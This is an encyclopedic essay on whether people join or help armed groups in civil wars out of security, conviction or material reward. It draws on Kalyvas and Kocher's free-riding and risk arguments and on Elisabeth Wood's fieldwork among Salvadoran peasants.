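# Security versus conviction as motives for joining sides in civil wars

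## Why joining a side in a civil war needs explaining

In a civil war, armed groups inside one country fight over who will govern all or part of it. The fighters depend on civilians, who feed them, hide them, tell them where the enemy is and sometimes take up arms themselves. Such help is dangerous. The civil war in El Salvador (1980–1992) killed more than 75,000 of the country's five million people. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* (2003), the political scientist Elisabeth Wood notes that activists there risked death even if they had never worked with the guerrillas. Yet about a third of the peasants in the areas she studied supported the rebels.

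Scholars give three kinds of motive for joining or helping a side in a civil war. People act from security when they think taking part will improve their own or their family's chance of survival. They act from conviction when they think the side is right or just, or when helping it is a matter of dignity, whether or not they gain by it. They act for material reward when they want the pay, loot, land or position that a side gives to those who take part. Scholars disagree about how much each motive explains, and in which wars.

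### What counts as joining

Enlisting is only the most visible way to join a side. Wood's book has photographs of rural Salvadorans supplying tortillas to guerrilla troops, an elderly woman delivering goods to a rebel camp, and members of a local rebel militia. Help that stops short of fighting, such as food, shelter or information, is called collaboration. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, treats support as a continuum from full association with one side, through neutrality, to full association with the other. People also withhold support by degrees. They may shirk, dodge taxes or flee, secretly inform for the enemy, or openly change sides, sometimes as a whole village.

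Small acts of support can matter a great deal. The Vietcong, the Communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam, were content with one or two secret collaborators in a government-controlled hamlet. Such acts can also lead to deeper involvement. Kalyvas retells the story of a Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in the war but gave food to contra rebels he met by chance in the forest. He found it hard to return to neutrality, became a courier, and ended up a full combatant under pressure from both the rebels and state security.

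Many people hardly choose at all. By one estimate, at least 80 percent of the Soviet partisans after the spring of 1942 joined unwillingly or because they had no alternative. A former Vietcong member, asked whether he had joined voluntarily, said that support could be called neither voluntary nor involuntary.

Committed supporters are usually few. The political scientist Mark Lichbach gathered evidence for a "five percent rule" that only about one person in twenty becomes an active and militant supporter. A study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 found an average of 7 percent, counting both sides together. Wood's figure of one third is much higher, perhaps partly because she counted quieter kinds of help and left out peasants who had fled.

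### What people want and what they do

Visible support is a poor guide to belief. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a farmer could sit through a midnight antigovernment rally, acting outraged while a Communist organiser watched. The next morning, the same farmer could send his children to the government's new school and vote in front of the hamlet chief. The local Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communists.

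Private evidence sometimes contradicts public impressions. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in France opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime listed as terrorism. Contrary to what observers had assumed, 3,976 of the writers expressed hostility to the resistance and only 142 expressed sympathy. But anyone who suspected that a censor would read the letter had good reason to sound loyal.

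Kalyvas concludes that studies of wartime violence should set individual motives aside and look at control. He argues that the more firmly one side holds a place, the more people there collaborate with it. He cites research on a region of northern Greece where the Communist vote in 1936 poorly predicted how many local men joined the Communist-led resistance in 1942–1944. A village's distance from the opposing army's main base predicted this almost perfectly, with a higher share of men joining in villages farther away. Prewar politics seemed to make a difference only among villages at the same distance. This is strong evidence that belief alone did not determine which side people joined. It does not establish their motive, however, since men in remote villages were both safer from the army and easier for rebel recruiters to reach.

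### War without front lines

Most civil wars since 1945 have been insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases and avoid open battle. Kalyvas calls this irregular war. It divides a country into areas where the government's troops and officials move safely day and night, areas where the rebels keep them out, and contested areas in between. In a contested village, soldiers may come by day and guerrillas by night, and each may punish villagers for helping the other.

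Fighters and spies hide among civilians, so each side struggles to tell enemies from bystanders. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with the insurgents. The problem hurts governments most, because the weaker side hides, but rebels face it too. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action.

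Civilians often know who the fighters are, so their silence or their information can decide who lives. An army or a rebel group needs that information to use selective violence, which targets people for what they are believed to have done, as when paramilitaries in Northern Ireland shot informers. A group that lacks it may punish a whole village instead. This is indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or what group they belong to. In practice the two kinds overlap. Salvadoran killers left the corpses of activists, activists' relatives and mere suspects at a road junction on the coastal highway, and a young woman from a nearby hamlet told Wood that everyone who stayed in the area looked like a guerrilla to the authorities.

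Someone deciding whether to help one side can stay safe by doing nothing if violence is selective and accurate, but doing nothing offers much less protection if violence is indiscriminate.

### The collective action problem

People who want a rebellion to succeed may still have no reason to join it. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay. The collective action problem is that each person would rather leave it to others to provide a benefit that everyone will share. Enjoying the benefit without helping to provide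 it is called free riding. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the same reasoning to revolt, where the price of taking part may be death. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version of the model. Suppose a rebel victory would bring land reform worth B to a certain farmer, and that joining has an expected private cost c, from injury, punishment or lost work. The farmer may face any of three situations:

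| Situation | Farmer joins | Farmer stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels win with or without him | B − c | B |
| Forces are so even that he tips the balance | B − c | 0 |
| Government wins with or without him | −c | 0 |

Joining leaves the farmer better off only in the middle row. If q is his estimate of the chance that he is in that row, his expected gain from joining rather than staying home is qB − c. Suppose the reform is worth 1,000 days' wages to him and q is one in 10,000. Then qB is a tenth of a day's wage, which a single lost day of work outweighs, even without the risk of being shot. B may also be years away. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, note that by 1999 the typical civil war since the Second World War had lasted sixteen years, and that many ended in victory for the state.

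The result holds however large the shared grievance is, as long as q is tiny. Apolte (2015) infers in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that how badly a population suffers does not predict whether it will revolt. Tullock expected dictators to be overthrown mainly by officials around them, who can decide the outcome and can hope for high office afterwards. Some later economists replied with threshold models, in which the danger to each rebel falls as more people rebel, so a small change in what people expect others to do can set off a mass uprising. These models help explain sudden revolutions, but they do not show that suffering predicts revolt.

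The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, objects that the paradox troubles only egoists. Suppose that 50,000 families would each gain as much as the farmer. To someone who counts every family's gain equally, the same one-in-10,000 chance is worth 5,000 days' wages, and joining may be quite reasonable. Tullock had thought that the public good would carry only "very slight weight" in the decision. On the arithmetic, Tännsjö is right as long as the war is close enough for one more recruit to have some chance of affecting the outcome. But his reply applies only to people who care about strangers nearly as much as about themselves, and how many such people there are is an empirical question.

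### Ways out of the problem

Olson's answer was the selective incentive, a reward only for those who take part or a punishment only for those who do not. Trade unions use it when they make membership a condition of employment. Rebels can pay their recruits, let them loot, or threaten those who refuse to join. In *The Rational Peasant* (1979), the political scientist Samuel Popkin found selective incentives in colonial Vietnam. According to Courtois and colleagues' summary, Catholic priests, religious sects and the Communist-led Viet Minh represented peasants in court disputes with landlords, helped them with officials and got their rents reduced, but only if the peasants joined.

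Olson also accepted that small groups can manage without such devices, and that social pressure works among people who meet face to face. Rebel units are often groups of this kind. One historian examined battalions of the Irish Republican Army from 1916 to 1923 and found that brothers made up between 37 and 58 percent of the men.

The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that selective incentives don't explain how a rebel organisation begins. Somebody must build the organisation before it can hand out rewards, and the founders run the greatest risks with nobody to reward them. Hope of power might motivate some founders, but Lenin told young workers in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. A speech to young socialists is weak evidence of private motives, but it fits poorly with the idea that he was acting in the hope of future office.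 Kalyvas and Kocher focus on followers instead of founders. They argue that there have always been a few people willing to start an insurgency, and that we need to explain why large numbers follow them.

Other scholars look for benefits in taking part itself. Tullock allowed for an "entertainment value", though he thought people would accept only modest risks for fun. In 1974 the economist Morris Silver replaced this with a "psychic income" that included a sense of duty as well as a taste for adventure. Wood gives a similar explanation for Salvadoran peasants, who in her view acted from moral outrage and from pride in asserting themselves. These benefits do not depend on victory, so the tiny size of q no longer matters. But if every act of rebellion counts as proof that the rebel enjoyed some inner reward, the theory can explain any rebellion, so its defenders need evidence of the reward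 apart from the act.

Staying home may also be dangerous, and the farmer's calculation left out the expected loss from doing so, h. With h included, the gain from joining becomes qB − (c − h), and once h is as large as c, free riding saves nothing. Kalyvas and Kocher hold that this often happens in insurgencies.

Material reward is a selective incentive, and conviction works mostly through the value of taking part, but security can match more than one of these answers. It can enter as a threat against those who refuse, as flight from a village that has become a target, or as a club good, a benefit such as protection that group members share and outsiders do not get. Jeremy Weinstein, another political scientist, argues that the balance between pay and belief depends on what a rebel group has to offer. Individuals also mix motives. A study of Frenchmen in Marseille who joined the Waffen-SS,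 based on written records from the time, put the share with mixed motives as high as 80 percent.

### An older quarrel over Vietnam's peasants

The dispute took an earlier form in the 1970s. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), James Scott argued that Southeast Asian peasants lived so close to hunger that they valued safety above profit and believed everyone had a right to a bare living. The book opens by comparing them to a man standing up to his neck in water, whom a ripple could drown (Galvin 2021, in *Peasant Studies*). According to Scott, Vietnamese villages had once lent land to families whose crops failed, and landlords had reduced their claims after bad harvests. He argued that French colonial taxes and fixed rents ended these guarantees, and that peasants rebelled because the new order violated their sense of justice.

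Popkin answered that the old villages had never been so kind. Village notables used the common land to enrich themselves, and peasants backed whichever organisers could improve their lives. His best evidence came from the provinces of Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh, where peasants rebelled during a famine in 1930–1931. A worse famine at the turn of the century had killed 30,000 people there but led to no widespread protest. By 1930, however, more than 300 Communists were there to organise the peasants.

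The comparison shows that hunger alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence against Scott's claim, which concerned broken obligations more than hunger. According to the review of both books in The New York Review of Books, the evidence on precolonial villages was also sparse and unreliable. And the presence of 300 organisers does not show whether peasants followed them for lower rents or out of anger at the landlords.

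## Joining for safety

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) explains how civilians behave without taking a position on what most of them believe. He points out that popular support can mean an attitude, such as liking the rebels' programme, or an action, such as hiding a fighter. The villagers of Hiep Hoa showed that such actions are a poor guide to what people think.

Kalyvas criticises writers who infer from the outbreak of a rebellion that people must have rejected the government. He calls this inference either circular or false, because people who detest a government have no real choice to make until an organisation challenges it. Other writers infer belief from visible help. In the debate over American intervention in Vietnam, supporters of the Vietcong and supporters of the government each treated peasants' help for their own side as sincere and help for the other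 side as coerced. The peasants' behaviour was consistent with both interpretations.

The motives also vary too much for a single explanation. Three scholars list five, eight and twenty-seven reasons for joining or helping armed groups. One Chinese peasant said he joined the Communists mainly because a government officer had kicked over his basket of melons and scolded him for selling them.

Kalyvas therefore assumes only that an insurgency needs a committed part of the population, whatever its reasons, and that most other people have weak or changeable preferences. Their help comes from some mixture of persuasion and coercion. Kenneth Matthews, a BBC correspondent whom Greek Communist rebels kidnapped in 1948, gave British officials a similar account after his release. He thought that no more than 1 percent of the people in rebel territory really favoured the rebels, but that most would settle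 down under rebel rule if they expected it to last. His figure is only a former captive's impression. Kalyvas sets beliefs aside as a choice of method, which does not show that conviction is rare.

### Survival and sympathy

Kalyvas gives a reason to expect fear to outweigh sympathy as a war goes on. Fighting ruins the local economy, so each side has fewer benefits to hand out, while threats still require few resources. In Vietnam, wealthier peasants fled their villages and the Vietcong gave their land to the poor. But the insecurity that had driven them out also made the land dangerous and unprofitable to farm, and survival replaced land as the villagers' most pressing concern. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962, but later they often relied on a draft.

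People may keep their sympathies and still not act on them. In a largely autobiographical novel by the Italian writer Beppe Fenoglio, a peasant tells an anti-Fascist partisan that the villagers know the partisans are the better side but live in constant fear. A detailed study of German-occupied Ukraine concluded that daily calculations of survival mattered much more than either pro-German feeling or Soviet patriotism. In its internal documents, though not in its public rhetoric, the Chinese Communist Party repeatedly complained that willing heroes became scarce as the danger rose.

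A side's threats work only where it can carry them out. Kalyvas argues that this is partly why people tend to collaborate with whichever side controls their area, even if they preferred the other side before the war. Their collaboration then strengthens that side's control.

The same wish for safety can lead people to opposite sides. Young Frenchmen who wanted to escape forced labour in Germany were more likely to join the Resistance if they lived in the countryside, and the Milice, a militia that worked with the Germans, if they lived in a city. Using judicial records, the historian Paul Jankowski estimated that between a quarter and a third of the men in the Milice had joined to avoid the labour draft and only about 5 percent from conviction. Men in trouble for collaborating had good reason to play down their beliefs, so the 5 percent figure may be too low. But if conviction had been the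 main motive, the choice of side would probably not have depended so much on where a man lived.

### Comparing the dangers

Kalyvas and Kocher argue that taking up arms is often not the most dangerous choice in a civil war, although it looks more dangerous than keeping quiet or paying taxes to the stronger side.

The free-riding argument tacitly assumes that staying home carries almost no risk. This is reasonable for a riot or a protest march, since people who stay indoors are usually safe, and roughly right for a conventional war, in which civilians can tell from the front lines which places to leave. In an irregular war, soldiers who cannot tell rebels from bystanders may choose their victims by age, sex, ethnicity or village, and staying out of politics does not protect people from being chosen on these grounds.

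Kalyvas and Kocher find the assumption that joining is risky even in Wood's book on El Salvador. Wood supported it with evidence that poor farmers made up a very high share of the state's victims. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that this shows it was dangerous to be a poor farmer, but not whether farmers who took part were in more danger than those who did not.

What matters is the difference between two risks. Let r₁ be a villager's chance of dying violently in the coming year if he joins the rebels, and r₀ his chance if he stays out. Let L be the value he puts on his life. One recruit almost never decides a war, so the hope of tipping the balance can be left out. He then gains by joining if

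s > (r₁ − r₀)L

where s is everything else that joining brings him, such as food, pay or satisfaction, minus its other costs, such as lost work.

Suppose that r₁ is 5 percent and r₀ is 1 percent. This is the ordinary collective action problem, because s must make up for an extra 4 percentage points of risk of dying. If the army starts burning villages and r₀ rises to 5 percent, the right-hand side falls to zero, and any small advantage makes joining worthwhile. If r₀ rises to 8 percent, the right-hand side becomes negative. A villager who cares only about survival will then join without any reward, and may even put up with a group he mildly dislikes.

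A villager has to guess the risk of death for both fighters and civilians, and Kalyvas and Kocher warn that people may misjudge the danger. He may also care about other people's safety. One recruit to the Milice explained that if he had left for an unknown Resistance band, his family might have suffered reprisals. A rebel may be safer in the mountains than at home but put his parents in more danger by leaving, and a comparison of deaths among fighters and civilians would not show this.

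Kalyvas and Kocher support their argument with data from Phoenix, an American-backed programme for hunting Vietcong agents, and from the Argolid region of Greece. They also suggest why being outside the group might be so dangerous.

### Why innocent people are easier to catch

Staying out can be dangerous even when an army tries to kill only rebels. The army's list of suspects includes some innocent people, often because a neighbour with a private grudge has denounced them. Real rebels have training in how to hide, get warnings of raids, and can use their organisation's safe houses, bunkers, escape routes and hidden food. Innocent suspects have none of this and may not know that anyone suspects them. So even if soldiers search equally hard for everyone on the list, they catch a larger share of the innocent suspects than of the rebels.

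Kalyvas and Kocher retell the story of a Greek former Communist. An acquaintance warned him of a coming German raid, but he had cut his ties with the party and was doing nothing secret, so he saw no reason to run. The Germans arrested and executed him, while the people really working with the Communists escaped. Another Greek villager recalled that men with ties to the partisans used to sleep outside the village at night. When the Germans came, they found the men who had stayed home because they thought they were safe.

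Something similar happened in El Salvador on a much larger scale. About 70 percent of the people of El Mozote had left before the army massacred the rest. Several dozen of those who left had joined the rebels or supported the government. According to the anthropologist Leigh Binford, those the soldiers killed were the least politically committed.

These cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. At El Mozote, most of the survivors seem to have saved themselves by leaving, a third option besides joining or staying out. Kalyvas and Kocher answer that fleeing is also hard and dangerous. Peasants live off their land and abandon it only under great pressure, and soldiers may shoot men of fighting age who try to get away. This helps explain why refugee camps hold so many women, children and old people. Their answer is fair for young men in encircled districts, but weaker for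 families who can reach a safe town or a border.

### Protection as a club good

Danger at home gives people a reason to join a rebel group only if the group can make them safer. Protection is a club good because rebels can withhold it from free riders. For example, they can warn one village of a raid but not the next.

The Vietcong punished people who evaded their taxes by making them stay in hamlets that the government was shelling, so government shelling helped enforce rebel taxes. Kalyvas and Kocher infer that many rebel groups will welcome indiscriminate reprisals and may even provoke them. Historians of the Resistance say that few people in occupied France joined the rural bands until the Germans began to round up workers by force. The sociologist Jocelyn Viterna found that a significant number of women in El Salvador's guerrilla army had joined mainly to survive.

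When an armed group is too weak to protect villagers, they look for safety elsewhere. In Darfur they fled. In Guatemala, Peru and Chechnya many went over to the government. David Stoll, an anthropologist who worked in Guatemala, found that men joined the army's village patrols to protect themselves and their families from contact with guerrillas, which could provoke an army massacre. Many patrol members had themselves survived such massacres. Goodwin (2001) reports in *No Other Way Out* that peasants who refused to join also faced death threats. Men who served the army that had just killed their neighbours were probably seeking safety rather than acting from conviction.

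Most rebel armies stay small, although one would expect nearly everyone to try to join if life is safer inside a group than outside it. Kalyvas and Kocher suggest that the groups limit their own numbers. A band with little food and few weapons may prefer to have a few trained fighters and use its other sympathisers as a civilian network. Because protection is scarce, the band will also try to keep out people who want shelter but will not do their share of the work. The writer Primo Levi, who helped to set up a partisan band in the Italian mountains, remembered a flood of outcasts from the plain, some looking for an army that did not exist and others merely for protection, a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes.

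On this view, the size of a rebel army is a poor measure of how many people wanted to join it. This is plausible, but it makes the security account harder to test, because a small army may have had few volunteers or may have turned many away, and only a record of the people it rejected could show which. The argument also applies to every kind of group, since even the poorest may offer some protection. Kalyvas and Kocher contrast this with Weinstein's view, which they take to be that only well-funded groups offer such goods, mainly loot.

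### Earlier versions of the argument

Mason and Krane (1989) had already explained in *The Political Economy of Death Squads* why repression can either frighten people away from an opposition or drive them towards it. Carefully targeted killing may reduce active support, at least for a time. As the killing becomes less discriminate, doing nothing no longer guarantees safety, and people turn to the rebels for protection. In the terms used above, targeted violence mainly raises r₁, and indiscriminate violence raises r₀. Kalyvas and Kocher add that an army may try to be selective but miss its targets so often that its violence has much the same effect as indiscriminate violence.

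Mason and Krane, whose case study is El Salvador, argue that governments persist in indiscriminate killing, even if it creates rebels, because they are too weak to do much else. They lack the institutions, money or political will to carry out reforms, so they escalate the violence even though it has little chance of success.

In *No Other Way Out*, the sociologist Jeff Goodwin studies revolutionary movements in Southeast Asia, Central America and Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1991. He mainly argues that they responded more directly to political oppression and violence, usually indiscriminate, than to poverty or inequality. Few people join even rebels they agree with if joining will expose them to more state violence, or if they can get part of what they want by voting or petitioning. But when the state attacks people who have done nothing, they may take up arms or join an armed group in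 self-defence. Goodwin thinks that revolutionary groups may prosper less because of their ideology than because they offer some protection. He makes an exception for states strong enough to crush all resistance.

Goodwin extends the argument from joining to staying. Insurgencies in El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru continued after elections began, even though elections should let people press their demands without risking their lives. Those in the Philippines, Malaya and Venezuela faded. He attributes the difference to how the armed forces behaved. Rebels will not disarm if that leaves them in as much danger as before, or more. In El Salvador the army and its allies went on killing unarmed opponents throughout the 1980s. In the Philippines, Ramon Magsaysay, who became defence minister in 1950, punished soldiers who abused civilians, and the Communist-led Huk rebellion declined. Jesus Lava,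 the Communist party's secretary general at the time, said many fighters left because the repression was ending.

Land reform does not explain the defeat of the Huk rebellion in the Philippines. The best-known scheme resettled only about 950 families, and fewer than 250 of them had been involved with the Huks. In Malaya, the British moved some 600,000 people into guarded settlements where they had relatively little land, and the insurgency still collapsed.

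These comparisons support the security account, but the six wars differed in many ways besides how the armies behaved. Venezuela carried out a land reform that reached more than a quarter of its rural households. Malaya offered amnesties and substantial rewards for information, and its independence in 1957 removed one of the main reasons for fighting. Some Filipino rebels recalled that Magsaysay "understood that we weren't criminals" and that they wanted only what was rightfully theirs, which sounds at least as much like a wish for respect as a wish for safety.

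Goodwin argues that indiscriminate killing not only makes people seek protection but also persuades them that the state is beyond reform and that the revolutionaries were right about it. A single massacre may therefore lead people to join out of fear, conviction, or perhaps both.

### Where the argument applies

Kalyvas and Kocher limit their claim to insurgencies, including those against foreign occupiers. They exclude conventional civil wars such as Spain's of 1936–1939. Bombing may kill many civilians in such a war, but people behind a fixed front line usually cannot escape the danger by crossing to the other side.

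The argument also does not cover founders, who cannot be seeking the protection of a group that does not yet exist. Elster calls such people "everyday Kantians", after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should do their duty whatever others do. The security account can explain why others join only if people like this, or ambitious people, start a group and survive long enough to make it capable of protecting its members.

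Kalyvas and Kocher accept that recruitment has many causes besides the search for safety, and that violence is not always indiscriminate enough to make staying out as dangerous as joining. They expect the balance to vary between wars, and even more between places and periods within one war. They do not offer a general theory of recruitment or try to predict how many people will join. Goodwin likewise denies that there can be a general theory of revolutions.

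The account predicts that recruitment should be high where the state is absent, because nobody punishes those who join and the rebels can punish those who refuse. Recruitment should also rise where state violence is extreme, provided the rebel organisation survives and wants a larger army. It should fall where the government becomes better at picking out real rebels, or at least where people believe it has. This last prediction distinguishes the account from a simple theory that more killing always makes more rebels.

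### When the dangers are equal

If joining the rebels and staying out are equally dangerous, a villager who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer either. Whether villagers join must then depend on something other than fear.

Kalyvas and Kocher say that equal danger for fighters and civilians leaves room for explanations based on strong grievances, which the collective action problem had seemed to rule out. It leaves just as much room for trivial motives. William McNeill, a young American envoy in Greece who later became a well-known historian, described the attractions of serving in ELAS, the Communist-led resistance army. A soldier there lived better than an ordinary peasant and did less drudgery. He could also see himself as a hero, in the tradition of the bandits who had fought in Greece's war of independence. If staying at home was just as dangerous, either the material rewards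 or the pride could have been enough to make him join.

Safety is itself a motive for joining only if staying out is more dangerous. If the risks are equal, that merely removes an obstacle to acting on other motives, including conviction. Kalyvas and Kocher say that their evidence does not let them decide rigorously between the two cases. Proof that rebels died no more often than their neighbours would undermine Tullock's claim that joining is irrational, but it would not show that the rebels had joined to stay alive.

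The government of Mozambique had moved peasants into new villages that many of them hated. Thousands joined RENAMO, a rebel movement financed by South Africa, because it let them destroy these villages, but only after the rebels had made joining safer by gaining control of the area and shutting out the army. As Kalyvas notes, new villages were equally unpopular in Tanzania. No insurgent group challenged the state there, and the discontent never became a rebellion.

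## Joining from outrage and pride: El Salvador's insurgent peasants

Elisabeth Wood argues that peasants in rural El Salvador helped the rebels mainly out of conviction, not fear. They wanted to defy authorities who had humiliated them and killed their neighbours, and they took pride in finding that they could change how they lived. Wood published an early version of the argument as a chapter in *Passionate Politics* (2001), edited by Goodwin, Jasper and Polletta, and expanded it in her 2003 book.

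The rebels were the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla groups. Wood writes mainly about civilians who gave the FMLN food and information or joined peasant organisations allied with it, and much less about full-time fighters. She calls these civilians campesinos, a word that covers landless labourers as well as people with small farms.

### The estates before the war

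Wood worked in Usulután, a department on the coast, and in the town of Tenancingo. Neither side fully controlled these places during the war.

In Tierra Blanca, a town in Usulután, almost everyone had worked on the Hacienda California, where the Palomo family produced cotton, cattle and salt. Workers walked to the fields each morning past a security post and the gun ports of a fortified bunker. A neighbouring estate, La Normandía, covered 1,500 hectares and had its own airstrip. Three or four members of the National Guard, a state security force, always lived there. Landlords in export-farming areas had long housed guardsmen to put down unrest.

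Peasants told Wood about the humiliation as well as the poverty. The leader of one cooperative recalled that workers who lived on an estate could not disagree with anything the authorities said. If the landlord threw them out, they had nowhere to go but the roadside.

During the 1970s some peasants began to march and strike. In 1976 the president, Arturo Molina, announced a limited land reform, but landlords and hardline officers defeated it. When workers on the Hacienda California struck for higher wages in 1979, the guardsmen on the estate responded with growing violence. Wood (2003), in *From Political Mobilization to Armed Insurgency*, describes how Héctor Antonio Regalado, a landlord and dentist, recruited young men into what looked like a Boy Scout troop. They marched through town in uniform and killed dozens of teachers, trade unionists, students and other real or suspected activists.

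The killing was worst from about 1979 to 1983. In 1981, the human rights office of the Archdiocese of San Salvador recorded 12,501 political murders. Of the 6,718 victims whose occupations it knew, 76 percent were peasants. A Truth Commission sponsored by the United Nations later attributed more than 85 percent of the serious acts of violence it analysed to agents of the state or people working under their direction.

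The violence then declined, though it never stopped. Wood (2006), in *The Ethical Challenges of Field Research in Conflict Zones*, attributes this mainly to the United States' decision in late 1983 to press the Salvadoran army to restrain itself. Meanwhile, the rebels split their forces into small mobile groups. This led to a stalemate in the areas Wood studied, where the government could not restore the landlords' authority and the rebels could not keep the army out.

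Many peasants who had fled returned and began to farm land its owners had abandoned. On the Hacienda California they started planting corn and beans in 1983, at first in secret. When the government regained more control of Tierra Blanca, they paid rent to the Palomos. A few dozen tenants formed a cooperative in 1987 and elected militant leaders in 1990. In May 1991 the members took over the estate. The Palomos leased it to a powerful commercial farmer, who arrived with the National Guard, but the members blocked the entrance while journalists looked on. They eventually won title to part of the land.

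### How Wood gathered her evidence

Studies of peasant revolts often rely on government papers, police reports or the memoirs of revolutionary leaders, who usually come from another class. Wood asked participants why they had supported the rebels and nonparticipants why they had not. Over 26 months of fieldwork between 1987 and 1996, she interviewed more than 200 civilians in five areas, many of them several times. She also interviewed eight rebel commanders, about a dozen landlords, and army officers and officials.

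Supporters were eager to talk. In *Explaining Insurgent Collective Action*, Wood (2003) recalls driving up a dry river bed to meet three or four cooperative leaders and finding more than twenty people there. The interview took four hours because almost everyone wanted to describe what had happened to a brother or sister or how they had occupied some property.

In 1992 Wood asked members of a dozen cooperatives to draw maps of their land before and after the war. Few of them had ever seen a map. Each pair of maps took two days, and she did not pay the mapmakers. One elderly leader who could not read traced the boundaries with his finger while his grandson drew the line behind it. Most of the mapmakers signed their work after discussing whether this was safe. One added a note thanking Wood for "a remembrance of my work", which she takes as a deliberate play on words, referring to both the drawing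 and the cooperative.

Wood came to see the maps as evidence of a new political culture among the peasants. The maps are better evidence of pride than interview answers alone, because people gave up two days' work and some of their anonymity to make them. But they show how activists felt when the war was ending, and memory may have altered the motives people reported for their actions years earlier.

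Wood's choice of people and places also limits what she can show. A representative sample was impossible in wartime, so she relied on introductions from priests, nuns and local organisations, and the rebels checked her identity before she could work in their areas. She did no fieldwork where the rebels were absent, though she says such a place would have been the ideal contrast. She also regrets not interviewing more people who stayed out, because she has less material on them. She therefore has strong evidence of how supporters understood their own actions, but less evidence that their neighbours lacked the same resentments.

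A 1991 survey of contested areas provides some independent support. Of the peasants who had occupied land, 69 percent said that one should "almost never" trust the army, compared with 19 percent of farmers who owned their land. The occupiers' hostility may have been partly a result of the occupations, however, since soldiers and guardsmen were the people most likely to evict them.

### Why class, community and land were not enough

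Wood accepts that the war as a whole was a class struggle. The sociologist Jeffrey Paige argued in 1975 that agrarian revolutions happen where landlords live mainly off their land, and so can concede little, while workers live off wages and depend less on any one landlord. Paige's argument fits El Salvador well. The landed elite and the army answered demands for reform with repression, and hardly any owners of coffee estates or export firms supported the FMLN.

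Class can explain why most rebels were poor, but it is much less help in explaining which poor people took part, and it cannot explain why one labourer helped the guerrillas and another helped the army. In the areas Wood studied, both the rebels' supporters and the peasants who informed for the government or joined its patrols came from various groups among the rural poor.

Some scholars argue that people join risky collective action because they belong to strong communities, whose members know one another well enough to put pressure on anyone who shirks. Black churches and colleges, for example, sustained the civil rights movement in the American South. Wood argues that rural El Salvador had lost most of its traditional communities long before the 1970s. As coffee growing spread from the late nineteenth century, indigenous villages lost their common land. After an uprising in 1932, government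 forces killed tens of thousands of people, most of them indigenous, and indigenous culture virtually disappeared. Cotton and sugar estates later replaced older ties between landlords and peasants with wage labour, and people with too little land travelled far to find work. Using a survey from 1973, the Jesuit sociologist Segundo Montes described the rural poor as resigned to their misery and respectful of authority.

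This is a good argument against inherited village solidarity as the cause, but a weaker one against newer social ties. Wood herself writes that networks of religious activists brought many people into the marches of the 1970s, and friends from a Bible group may pressure one another just as villagers do.

In *Campesino Accounts of Insurgent Participation*, Wood (2003) gives most attention to material reward, which she rejects as an explanation for joining the rebels. Before the war, activism brought violence and few gains, and in the war's first years the rebels had little to give. From about 1984, anyone who stayed in the contested areas could farm abandoned land without supporting the rebels. Residents only had to refrain from informing on them and occasionally give them tortillas and water, as they also had to do for passing soldiers. Except for a short period in 1986, the rebels forced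 nobody to do more, and about two-thirds of the residents did no more. Land was therefore not a selective incentive, and neither was freedom from the landlords or the few public services that the FMLN provided where it acted as a local government. Wood also rejects protection as an explanation, because the rebels could offer little of it in these areas.

She does not deny that peasants wanted land or that the lack of it was one of their main grievances.

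Wood recognises that her argument against land as a reason for helping the rebels does not hold for the end of the war. According to her *Chronology of El Salvador's Civil War*, an agreement of September 1991 promised that peasants occupying land would gain title to it. Once people could see that a settlement would include such a transfer, occupying land was worth the risk, and a wave of occupations followed. The takeover of the Hacienda California in May 1991 is poor evidence for motives other than gain, because it happened well into the peace talks and the members had been paying rent until then. The people who helped the rebels in the early 1980s are a much better test, because they ran the greatest risks when there was almost nothing to gain.

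### Three reasons for taking part

In her 2001 chapter, Wood calls the rewards that moved these people "emotional in-process benefits", meaning satisfactions that come only from taking part. A free rider can enjoy the land but not the satisfaction of having defied the landlord. In her view, the peasants acted deliberately, in ways that served their interests and values, so their motives were not irrational.

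Wood's later work distinguishes three reasons for taking part. One is that people valued participation in itself. Wood writes that before the war, many joined the reform movement because they had become convinced that social justice was God's will. They had learned this from liberation theology, a movement in the Latin American Catholic Church that interpreted the Bible as a call to free the poor from oppression in this life. Priests and lay preachers brought it to parts of the Salvadoran countryside in the 1970s. Older religious customs, such as the veneration of particular saints, had generally encouraged people to accept their fate.

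The leader of a cooperative called El Carrizal told Wood that most people there traced the war to the Church. The leader thought the words of the Bible had "connected with a very deep injustice". Until then, people had treated scripture as remote from their own lives. A member of another community argued that God had made the land for everyone, and that the rich man had a right only to a plot the same size as everyone else's. Someone who believes this may think they have a duty to take part even if the movement is likely to fail, much like Elster's everyday Kantians.

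Another reason was defiance, which grew out of moral outrage at the landlords and above all at the killings. One activist said he used to cry with resentment when he could not finish his assigned task on a rich man's farm. Another supporter, whose neighbours were too frightened to help, used to remind them how much blood had already been shed in the struggle. Some peasants felt they would be less than human if they did not express their rage. Wood thinks some may also have wanted revenge.

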